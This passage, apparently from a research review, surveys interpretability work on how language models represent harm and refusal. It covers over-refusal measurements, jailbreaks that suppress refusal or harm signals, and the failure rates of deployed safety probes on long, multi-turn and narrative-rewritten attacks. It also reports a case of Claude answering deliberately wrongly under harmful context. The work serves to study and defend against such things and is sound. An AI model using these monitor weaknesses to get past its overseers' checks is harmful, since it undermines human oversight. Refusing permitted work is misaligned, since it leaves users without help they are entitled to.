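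The signal can also change during reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier to estimate, token by token, how likely a model was to refuse. In reasoning models that did poorly on safety tests, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the end. Better-aligned models, such as the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. A researcher who measured only the middle of the reasoning could conclude that both kinds of model were about to refuse.

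## Recognising harm and refusing

When a chat model declines to explain how to build a bomb, its activations probably represent the request as harmful before the reply begins. Harm recognition is this internal representation of content as harmful, whether or not the model refuses. Refusal is the behaviour of declining a request. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction can't separate the two, because it comes from comparing harmful requests, nearly all of which the models refused, with harmless ones, which they answered.

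To tell harm recognition and refusal apart, researchers have to sort requests by what the model did as well as by what the user asked for:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Intended refusal | Safety failure |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Ordinary help |

Joad and colleagues sorted their test prompts into these four groups, but neither label is as clear-cut as the table suggests. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a research note on small open models, gives the example of a user asking what proportions of two chemicals make an explosive. Making it is dangerous in a garage but may be fine in a laboratory, and the request can be worded the same way in both cases.

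Models also refuse inconsistently. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, sampled 20 replies to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) and recorded how often each model failed to refuse. The correlation between two models' rates was 0.984 when they shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for post-training, and 0.811 when they came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Which harmful requests a model answers therefore depends partly on chance, so researchers have to sort the requests into answered and refused again for each model.

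### What each comparison isolates

Suppose a layer has three dimensions, which track harm, refusal and topic. Topic here means subject matter and vocabulary that often accompany danger, such as weapons. The averages for the four groups might look like this (the values are invented):

| Group | Harm | Refusal | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, model refuses | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Harmful, model answers | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
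| Harmless, model refuses | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Harmless, model answers | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The usual comparison subtracts the harmless requests that the model answers from the harmful ones that it refuses. The result is (1, 1, 0.8), which mixes all three properties. Other comparisons hold one of them fixed:

| Comparison | Difference | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refusals minus answers | (0, 1, 0.3) | Refusal and some topic |
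| Harmless requests: refusals minus answers | (0, 1, 0.6) | Refusal and more topic |
| Requests the model answers: harmful minus harmless | (1, 0, 0.5) | Harm and topic |
| Requests the model refuses: harmful minus harmless | (1, 0, 0.2) | Harm and a little topic |

The last comparison is the least affected by differences in topic because over-refused requests tend to look dangerous. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* proposes analysing these two groups. To remove the remaining differences in topic, researchers have to match requests by subject, as Son and colleagues did with their sets of four prompts.

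Selection is harder to deal with, because a well-trained model answers few plainly harmful requests and may only weakly represent the harm in those it does answer. Comparing them with the harmful requests it refuses would then give a "refusal" direction that also reflects harm. When Joad and colleagues looked for refusal latents, they avoided these unusual cases by comparing only refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, but that comparison can't show whether a latent tracks refusal or harm.

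### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing the last token of the user's request with the last of the template's marker tokens, just before the reply. They had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without these marker tokens, which suggested that refusal forms there.

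They used all four groups to test this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At each position, they represented two clusters by their centres: harmful requests that the model refused ($\mu_{HR}$) and harmless ones that it answered ($\mu_{BA}$). For a request from either of the other groups, with activation $x$, they then measured which cluster was closer:

$$s(x) = \cos(x,\mu_{HR}) - \cos(x,\mu_{BA})$$

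A positive score means that the request is closer to the harmful requests that the model refused.

| Request | Closer cluster at the last token of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, model answers | Harmful, model refuses | Harmless, model answers |
| Harmless, model refuses | Harmless, model answers | Harmful, model refuses |

The activations group by harm at the end of the request and by behaviour at the end of the template. This pattern is specific to these positions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also examines the other marker tokens and the tokens just before the end of the request, but both groups clustered by harm in all the models only at the last token of the request.

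Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. The activations at the end of the template might still track harm, with the model misjudging it in exactly the cases where its behaviour is wrong. To rule this out, they used steering. They calculated a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, they report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. However, both directions come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones and differ mainly in token position, so low similarity alone doesn't show that one represents harm and the other refusal.

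Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals couldn't distinguish the two directions either. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognising harm led to agreement instead of refusal.

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
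|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The cake example alone is weak evidence about what the refusal direction represents, because "No" is both the right answer and a word that often begins a refusal. The bomb example is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", when it should have reinforced "Certainly" if the direction represented harm.

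On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction seems to elicit refusal words that depend on the context. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't show whether the model also represents a more general decision to decline.

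Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do. A monitor built from the harmfulness direction for one kind of harm may therefore miss others, even if a single refusal direction can cause refusal in all of them.

### Over-refusal

A model may refuse a harmless request because it misclassifies it as harmful, or it may represent the request as harmless and still refuse. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, requests that the models wrongly refused were closer to the harmless cluster at the last token of the request, so the error seems to have arisen after that token.

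*XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal. The prompts, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon, are safe but superficially resemble unsafe ones. It attributes over-refusal to lexical overfitting, in which models react too strongly to particular words and phrases. It also found that changing the system prompt affected over-refusal, but inconsistently.

Both explanations can be right, since an alarming word could contribute to refusal without changing the harm reading at the end of the request. The results may also differ between models and layers. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that harmless prompts the model refused and prompts it answered had overlapping values along the refusal direction at layer 11, so a researcher could not have used those values alone to predict which harmless requests the model would refuse. Ablating that direction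 still reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

A score on *XSTest* is a refusal rate on deliberately difficult prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter over-refusal. It also needs a companion test on harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would never over-refuse. Even with both tests, refusal rates don't show why a model refuses or answers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes the same point about prompts that hide a harmful request in a code. If refusals fall on these prompts, the model may no longer represent the harm, or it may represent the harm without using that information. Better safety data could help in the first case, while the second calls for repairing how later parts of the model use the signal. The study tried to distinguish the two cases with a classifier on the model's activations, but withdrew the result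 because the classifier was not good enough.

### Declining for lack of knowledge or ability

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. A user may ask for a stranger's birthday, ask a text-only model to play a song, or leave out a document that the model needs. Declining is appropriate in all three cases, so it would be misleading to count these refusals as over-refusals.

Ablating the safety direction ended most safety refusals in Joad and colleagues' tests, but roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the test sets unrelated to safety were still refused. Other components must therefore contribute to non-safety refusals, even though Son and colleagues found that safety and non-safety refusals share part of their direction.

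The wording of a refusal doesn't reliably reveal its cause. *XSTest* describes a version of Llama 2 that called a question about blowing up a balloon "not meaningful", while another version answered it readily. A researcher sorting refusals by their stated reasons would have classified the first reply as confusion, although the study found that this version was generally over-cautious.

### Harmful requests that models answer

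Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts that got a model to answer harmful requests generally had low scores for refusal, but some still had high scores for harm. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to work by weakening refusal without hiding the harm.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. They used Zhao and colleagues' two token positions and calculated the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The table shows the readings at layer 27.

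| Harmful request | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Active | Active |
| Request that gives the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Request that another model has rephrased | Suppressed | Active |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Zhao and colleagues' explanation fits the persona attack, but not the other two. The rephrased requests are especially hard to explain with a simple account of refusal, because the model answered them even though the refusal direction was active.

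The choice of layer also matters. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in late layers, so a researcher who looked only at layer 12 might have concluded that the two directions were the same. Chua and colleagues found the same broad structure in five model families.

They then measured the first 32 tokens of the replies. They calculated a new refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers to the same requests. They obtained the harmful answers by ablating the original refusal direction. This comparison holds the request fixed, like the comparison between the two groups of harmful requests, but avoids the selection problem. They calculated the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones.

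Both directions became strongly active during the replies to persona and rephrased prompts. The code attack produced a weaker signal that was still distinguishable from harmless replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that models recognise harmful content as they write it, even if they didn't recognise the request as harmful. But the harmful and harmless replies also differ in topic, which may account for part of the signal. The finding is a reason for monitors to read the reply as well as the request.

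### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Given an activation $x$, it calculates

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x+b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the content is harmful. Researchers collect labelled examples and adjust $w$ and $b$, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$, an activation of (3, 1) gives a score of 4 and a probability of 98%, and an activation of (1, 2) gives a score of −1 and a probability of 27%. The concept activation vectors used on image networks come from the same kind of classifier.

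A probe's high accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information that separates the two labels, and that a weighted sum can extract it. As with concept activation vectors, that information may reflect the topic, for example, rather than the intended property. Lookalike prompts such as those in *XSTest* can help expose this. Even a probe that classifies them correctly doesn't show that the model uses the information.

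Latent Guard, a safeguard proposed by Zhao and colleagues, works similarly. It classifies a request as harmful or harmless depending on whether the activation at the request's last token is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On persuasive jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. It also did well on harmless requests that the models had refused.

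Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its harm signal largely unchanged. If that holds more widely, a monitor could still detect harmful requests after a model has stopped refusing them. It would not prevent misuse of an open model, because users can run the model without the monitor.

### Probes in deployed systems

Probes are attractive to developers because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so they add little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion per token.

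The group, at Anthropic, trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each label applied to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. To avoid training the probe to flag the harmless beginning, they averaged its scores over 16 tokens and gave more weight in training to positions with high averages:

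$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With $\tau=1$ and averages of −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%, so the loss depends almost entirely on the third position. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

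Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack earlier systems, using a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The set of attacks was fixed, so nobody was adapting them to the probe.

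The production system uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations led to a flag. The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. In roughly 1,700 hours of trying to break the whole system, probe and classifier together, testers found one serious vulnerability, an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

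*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of how probes fail. The Google DeepMind group trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with the same model prompted as a classifier. The linear probe in the table averages its scores over all tokens. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, and the rolling probe does this within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

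| Test | Linear probe | Attention probe | Rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks within very long prompts | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
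| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, and 900,000 tokens of surrounding code score −1 each. The average is almost −1, so the probe does not flag the prompt. Using only the highest-scoring window keeps the score of 5. However, taking a maximum also gives harmless text more chances to be flagged, and one such design flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

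The probes in the table were not trained on long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data, an attention probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. Training on relevant examples is not always enough, since the probes were trained on attacks spread over several turns and still missed many of them. No probe design was best on every test.

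In setting the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which handled only the uncertain cases. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

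### Detecting harm and changing the response

These systems use a probe to decide whether to call another classifier or block a reply. They don't change the model's activations along the probe's direction, and a probe that detects well may give a poor direction for making such changes.

Suppose a layer stores harm $s$ and the formality of the text $n$ as the activation $(s+n,\;n)$. The probe direction (1, −1) recovers harm exactly, because the subtraction cancels formality. But when harm rises by 1, the activation changes by (1, 0). A researcher who adds (1, −1) to increase harm also lowers the second number, which makes the text register as less formal. Ablating the probe direction gives $(n+s/2,\;n+s/2)$, so half of the harm signal remains in the first number, where later layers may still use it. The direction (1, 0) is better for steering, although it is a worse detector because its output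 also depends on formality.

A correctly labelled harm feature can also have little influence on refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) selected latents linked to refusal for seven kinds of harm in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some latents were common to all seven kinds, and others were specific to only some. Intervening on the common latents reduced refusals far more than intervening on the specific ones, even on the kind of harm the specific latents came from. In Llama, intervening on the specific latents alone had little effect.

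Yeo and colleagues suggest that the specific latents represent concepts such as drugs or violence and affect refusal only indirectly, while the common ones are closer to the decision to refuse. If so, a latent for drugs might be useful for monitoring drug requests, but editing it might be a poor way to correct over-refusal of questions about medicines.

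## Circuits for refusal

A refusal direction or a harm probe shows where in a model a signal appears, but not how the model computes that signal from the words of a request or how the signal leads to a refusal. For that, researchers need a circuit, which includes both the features and the connections between them. In InceptionV1, they could read the connections off the weights between neighbouring layers. A transformer's weights are also fixed after training, but attention recalculates the strength of the connection between two tokens for each text.

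### The query-key score

The weight from InceptionV1's window detector to its car detector is the same for every image, so that weight and the window detector's activation are enough to calculate how much the window detector contributes to the car detector.

An attention head adds a step. Take a token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, with residual streams $x_i$ and $x_j$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and $x_j$ by a key matrix $W_K$, and takes the dot product of the results:

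$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

This is the query-key score. The head turns its scores for token $i$ and all earlier tokens into attention weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

It then adds $\sum_j a_{ij} W_V x_j$ to the stream of token $i$, where $W_V$ is another fixed matrix. (The formulas leave out some rescaling.)

Suppose a feature for bombs is active at an early token and would raise a harm feature at the last token by 2 if an attention head attended only to the early token. If the head splits its attention between two tokens, with scores of 3 for the early one and 0 for the other, the early token gets 95% of the attention and the harm feature rises by 1.9. If different wording reverses the scores, the early token gets 5% and the harm feature rises by 0.1, even though the model's weights are the same.

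Part of the score can still be read from the weights. If each stream is a sum of feature directions $d_a$ multiplied by activations $f_a$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a\sum_b f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\,\big[(W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)\big]$$

The number in square brackets is fixed for each pair of features, but it matters only when both features are active, and its effect on attention depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A dictionary of one million features also has a trillion pairs for every head.

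Plotting which words a head attends to is much easier, but such plots can mislead. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested this on strings of matched brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The last unmatched opening bracket determines which closing bracket may come next, so the intuitive solution is a head that attends to that bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads like this. But the two-layer transformers that Wen and colleagues trained typically did not show this pattern, even when they were at least 97% accurate.

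They also proved that many different attention patterns can work. Their main theorem is about two-layer models whose first layer encodes only the type and depth of each bracket. Under minor conditions, such a model can be optimal only if the difference between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner is the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Attending equally to everything meets this requirement, but a reader can't learn anything about brackets from a plot of equal attention. Another theorem is that a large enough random transformer can be pruned to approximate any given transformer, so a single matrix need not show what the whole network computes.

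Brackets are far simpler than requests for help with a crime, so the theorems don't show how often attention plots mislead in chat models. Wen and colleagues add that their results don't contradict research on circuits, which considers several components together. A head that attends strongly to "poison" in a harmful request is a reasonable candidate for part of a refusal circuit, but its attention plot alone is not evidence that it belongs to one.

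### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for tracing how features produce one another and the output on a single prompt. The method holds the attention pattern fixed to handle changing attention.

The researchers begin by training a substitute for the model's MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer $\ell$, the substitute output is

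$$\hat y^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k\le \ell} W^{k\to\ell} a^{(k)}$$

where $a^{(k)}$ contains the activations of the units that read at layer $k$. Only around a hundred units are active at each token. The researchers label these units and call them features. The substitute is imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which left out the easiest ones.

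For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore add back whatever the substitute got wrong, as error terms that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns and some rescaling factors at the original model's values. The result matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, and the connections between its features are linear. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

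$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the paths between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If the activation is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can rank the causes of its activation. On another prompt the attention would be different, and so would $w_{s\to t}$.

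Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. It typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers manually group features that have similar labels.

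The graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same output through different steps, so researchers test the graph's predictions on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

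The interventions hold activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so some of the agreement with the graph before that layer is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in what the model writes.

Freezing attention also leaves query-key scores out of the graph. The graph includes the information that a head moves from one token to another, but it doesn't show why the head attended there. In a prompt that asked for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected attention patterns.

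### A general feature for harmful requests

Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals backwards from "I", the word that usually begins them. In their graph for a direct question about how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Combined with "make", these activate features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features for conversations between a user and an assistant, they activate features for harmful requests and refusals, which raise the probability of "I".

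Some refusals require an inference. Claude declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, although it would advertise either product alone. A filter that checked for forbidden words one at a time could not distinguish these requests.

Lindsey and colleagues traced connections between features using the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how strongly features affect each other across prompts. They started from a feature for many kinds of harmful requests and found that its inputs included features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems. These input features mostly activate on ordinary text, not on chats. Working forwards from the same starting feature, they found refusal features in later layers. In attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential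 when the model refused. These features were also strongly connected to each other in the global weights.

This structure resembles the circuits of InceptionV1, where detectors for windows and wheels feed a car detector. It also fits Yeo and colleagues' suggestion that latents for specific kinds of harm affect refusal only indirectly. The output weights of Claude's refusal features clustered weakly into several groups, which suggests a mechanism more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

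Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many separate harms, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a general feature for harmful requests. As evidence, they report that transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This evidence is weak. Pretraining text contains few assistant refusals, so a transcoder trained on it could miss refusal features that the model has.

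A jailbreak that disguised the word "bomb" gave better evidence about what triggers the general feature. Claude spelled out the word and began to answer before it refused. When it had written the word, features for bombs were active, but features for making one were not. When the researchers activated one of the bomb-making features at that point, this activated the harmful-request features and could cause an immediate refusal. Activating more general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. The circuit therefore seems to respond to a dangerous topic combined with a request, not to the topic alone. However, the researchers set the bomb-making feature to ten times the activation it had later in the reply, so the test doesn't show how strong the connection normally is.

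The graphs leave out attention patterns, and the most important part of the mechanism in the same jailbreak evidently ran through them. Claude's refusal came at the start of its second sentence, with the word "However", and features for the beginning of a sentence appeared to help cause it. When the researchers set those features to zero and kept attention frozen, Claude mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly. When they let attention change, the same intervention made Claude continue to answer.

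Other features are involved when Claude declines because it doesn't know something. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations with a user, and features for familiar people or topics suppress it. Claude apologised when asked which sport a person with an unfamiliar name played, but named an apparently random sport when Lindsey and colleagues activated the features for known answers. Contrary to prediction, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline a question about Michael Jordan. The interventions also generally had to be much stronger than the natural activations. These findings are compatible with the shared refusal axis that Son and colleagues measured in other models, because different features can contribute to the same output.

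Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers also think the method would very likely miss important safety-related computations, so an audit that finds nothing suspicious would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

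### Harm features inside attention

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines the query-key scores that attribution graphs leave out. It presents the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers began each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so Claude was not consistently choosing the wrong answer to mislead the user.

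The researchers considered three explanations. Claude might represent the wrong answer as true in a harmful context. It might select the right answer and then switch to the wrong one in a late layer. Or refusal features might interfere with the attention heads that normally select the answer.

To test the first possibility, the researchers used a feature in Claude that activates on correct answers. The harmful statement weakened the feature's activation overall, but in 93% of cases the feature was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one. In those cases, the model had kept the information about which answer was right but failed to use it.

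The attention heads that select an answer normally attend to the correct option and copy its letter forward. With the harmful statement, they often attended to the wrong option. The error was therefore already present when they copied the letter, which rules out a late layer switching the answer.

The interference came from a feature that the researchers called "refuse and redirect". In a broad collection of text, it activates when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, this feature contributes to the query, while features that detect harmful phrases contribute to the keys. Together they lower the query-key score. In one such head, their interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had no notable interaction with the feature for correct answers, so it seems to reduce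 attention to an option because the option looks harmful, whether or not it is correct.

The invented scores in the table show how this could work. The correct option gains points for being correct, and both options lose points for appearing harmful. The correct option loses more, presumably because it contains the information the user could misuse.

| Situation | Score of correct option | Score of wrong option | Attention to correct option |
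|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Harmful statement | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
| Refusal feature suppressed | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Harm feature removed from correct option | 2 | −0.5 | 92% |
| Harm feature raised on wrong option | −1 | −2 | 73% |

Suppressing the refusal feature in the real model restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This is strong evidence that the feature causes most of the errors by changing attention, since the narrower intervention doesn't alter the feature's other effects.

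Interventions on harm detection worked less well. Reducing the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, although the simple model in the table predicts that it should. Raising the feature on the wrong option increased accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to steer more layers, including earlier ones. They suggest that the harm signal may be spread over several features and layers, so that reducing one feature leaves enough of the signal in the others. Parts of the activations that the features did not capture also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not explain.

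The researchers identified a refusal feature in this circuit, found its negative interaction in the weights, and showed that suppressing it has the predicted effect, but they did not find a complete set of harm features or trace how the words of the statement produce them. For curve detectors, by contrast, researchers named the main inputs and rebuilt the circuit by hand.

The same mechanism may play a role in other refusals. The researchers searched for more features that interact negatively with "refuse and redirect" and found one for users who list medical symptoms. Claude typically advises such users to see a doctor. The researchers saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and Claude offered a legitimate template. If the pattern holds up, suppressing "refuse and redirect" to fix an unhelpful medical reply could also weaken the response to fraud.

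The base model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement, so the behaviour came from post-training. Anthropic leaves open whether post-training created the mechanism or repurposed one the base model already had.

### Components that build the refusal direction

The study of two-choice questions explains one narrow behaviour. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards et al., 2026) investigates which parts of four open models build the refusal direction, treating each attention layer and each MLP as one component.

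Ablating the refusal direction from the residual stream at one layer removes what all the earlier components have written along it. Siu and colleagues instead ablated the direction from the outputs of selected components, and looked for a small selection with nearly the same effect. There were too many combinations to test, so they started with every earlier component and repeatedly dropped the one that seemed to matter least. They measured the effect on 512 harmful prompts not used in the search.

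| Model | Share of earlier components selected | Share of full effect | Share of full effect, using about half the dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 93.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 87.8% |

A smaller selection can match the full effect because it is compared with ablation at a single layer, which may not be the most effective intervention.

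The researchers also ablated the direction only from the components they had left out. This had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi (1.6% and 3.3%), but a larger one in Mistral (17.8%) and Qwen (34.6%). Mistral and Qwen may therefore build the direction in more than one way. The search could also have ended with a different set, because removing one component can make others compensate. When Siu and colleagues broke ties at random, a core of 8 to 12 components remained.

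Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the researchers could calculate each one's share of the refusal direction. The selected components together account for 50% to 63% of it. Attention layers make the largest individual contributions, and the MLPs make smaller ones across more layers. Two of Qwen's MLPs contribute negatively to the direction, but leaving either out of the set weakened the effect.

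The smaller intervention also reduced accuracy much less in Phi-4 Mini. Ablating the direction from every earlier component lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on MMLU and 28.1 on GSM8K. With only the selected components and about half of the dimensions, the losses were 2.0 and 1.4 points. The difference was small in the other three models, so the advantage has not been shown to generalize.

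The finding about dimensions is less informative than it looks, because the refusal directions are hardly more concentrated than random ones. For each model, Siu and colleagues kept the largest entries of the refusal direction until these accounted for 95% of its squared length, which took between 51% and 54% of the entries. A direction whose entries are random draws from a normal distribution would need about 55%.

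Siu and colleagues argue that the refusal direction lines up with particular entries of the residual stream. As evidence, they rotated the direction at random, applied the same procedure, and found that the effect almost disappeared. But they did not rotate the activations, so the rotated direction was essentially random, and ablating a random direction should do little no matter how many entries it uses. A better control would rotate the activations as well.

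### Whether a set this large is a circuit

Each set has 10 to 13 components and many InceptionV1 circuits have a dozen or fewer features, but a component can be much larger than a feature. Each of those features is a single neuron with a readable label, while one MLP in these models contains thousands of neurons. Nobody has labelled what the selected components compute or traced the connections between them. Siu and colleagues call the sets "mechanisms" to distinguish them from circuits of neurons.

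Arora and colleagues tested whether a proposed circuit could produce the right verb on its own, whereas Siu and colleagues left all the components in place and removed one direction from the outputs of selected ones. Their results show that interfering with the selected components is enough to suppress most refusals, but not that these components can produce a refusal on their own.

The sets are therefore not circuits in the older sense, though they narrow down where to look for one. The groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer, since they have labels and connections, and some predictions based on them have succeeded. The harm-pressure study comes closest because it names the features on both sides of a connection and measures the connection in the weights, but it covers only one step of a refusal-like behaviour in one model.

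A larger circuit might still be useful if people could predict the effects of changing it. These effects are harder to predict in a larger circuit because each additional part may also contribute to behaviour other than refusal. Researchers could in principle completely describe a refusal circuit with thousands of neurons and still not know which neuron to change.

### Changing priorities

Some researchers think the difficulty lies in the methods, not the networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who had worked on the curve circuits, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's confusing late neurons, and blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. With later improvements to the design but the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that most neurons in much larger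 models are understandable too, but presents the argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could trace refusal through the model's own neurons and avoid the errors of a transcoder, though they would still have to explain attention and follow a great many neurons at once.

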